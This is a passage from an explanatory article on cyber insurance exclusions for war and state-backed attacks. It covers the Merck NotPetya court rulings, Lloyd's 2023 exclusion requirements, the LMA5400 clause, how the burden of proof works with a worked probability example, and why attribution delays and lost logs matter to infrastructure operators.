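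A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court upheld the decision in May 2023. The judges held that the exclusion applied only if military action was involved, and that malware spreading from accounting software to a drug company did not count, so it made no difference whether Russia was responsible. The insurers argued that "hostile" means antagonistic, so an exclusion covering peacetime should extend to any harmful act by a state. The court answered that it had to read exclusions narrowly, and that insurers who wanted to exclude cyberattacks could have written that into the policy.

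The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, just before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case. In 2022, the food company Mondelez settled a similar dispute with Zurich over a $100 million claim. So no supreme court has decided the question, and courts elsewhere might interpret the old wording differently.

### What newer policies exclude

Since 31 March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers' standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or defend itself. The policies must also set out how the parties will decide whether a state was responsible for an attack.

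Infrastructure operators are more exposed to this exclusion than most companies. A state-backed attack that stopped one city's traffic signals for a day would probably not impair the country's ability to function, so a policy might still cover it. An attack that cut off electricity to half the country could well be excluded, leaving the power company uninsured for some of the largest losses it could face.

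An insurer that relies on an exclusion for state-backed attacks normally has to prove on the balance of probabilities that it applies. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that a serious national outage was an attack and, if it was, a 60 per cent chance that a state was behind it. The combined chance is 42 per cent, so the insurer has to pay. If new evidence raises the second figure to 75 per cent, the combined chance becomes 52.5 per cent and the insurer owes nothing. A fairly small change in the evidence can therefore determine who bears a $50 million loss.

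Some property insurance treats accidents differently from malicious acts. LMA5400, a clause the London market introduced in 2019, excludes most losses from computer incidents. It makes an exception for a fire that follows a software error, but not for one that follows an attack. If three warehouse robots collided and caught fire under such a policy, the insurer would pay if the central computer had miscalculated their positions, but not if an intruder had altered them.

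Attribution can also take longer than an operator can wait for an insurance payment. Governments publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack. The Lloyd's market's first model clauses, from 2021, gave most weight to a statement by the government of the country where the damaged computers were, and let the insurer withhold payment while that statement was pending. A revised version from 2023 has the insurer and the customer consider whatever objectively reasonable evidence is available, which can include a government's statement. Much of that evidence will be the operator's own logs. An operator that restarted everything on the first day may have lost those logs, and so have little evidence to dispute an insurer's claim that a state was responsible.
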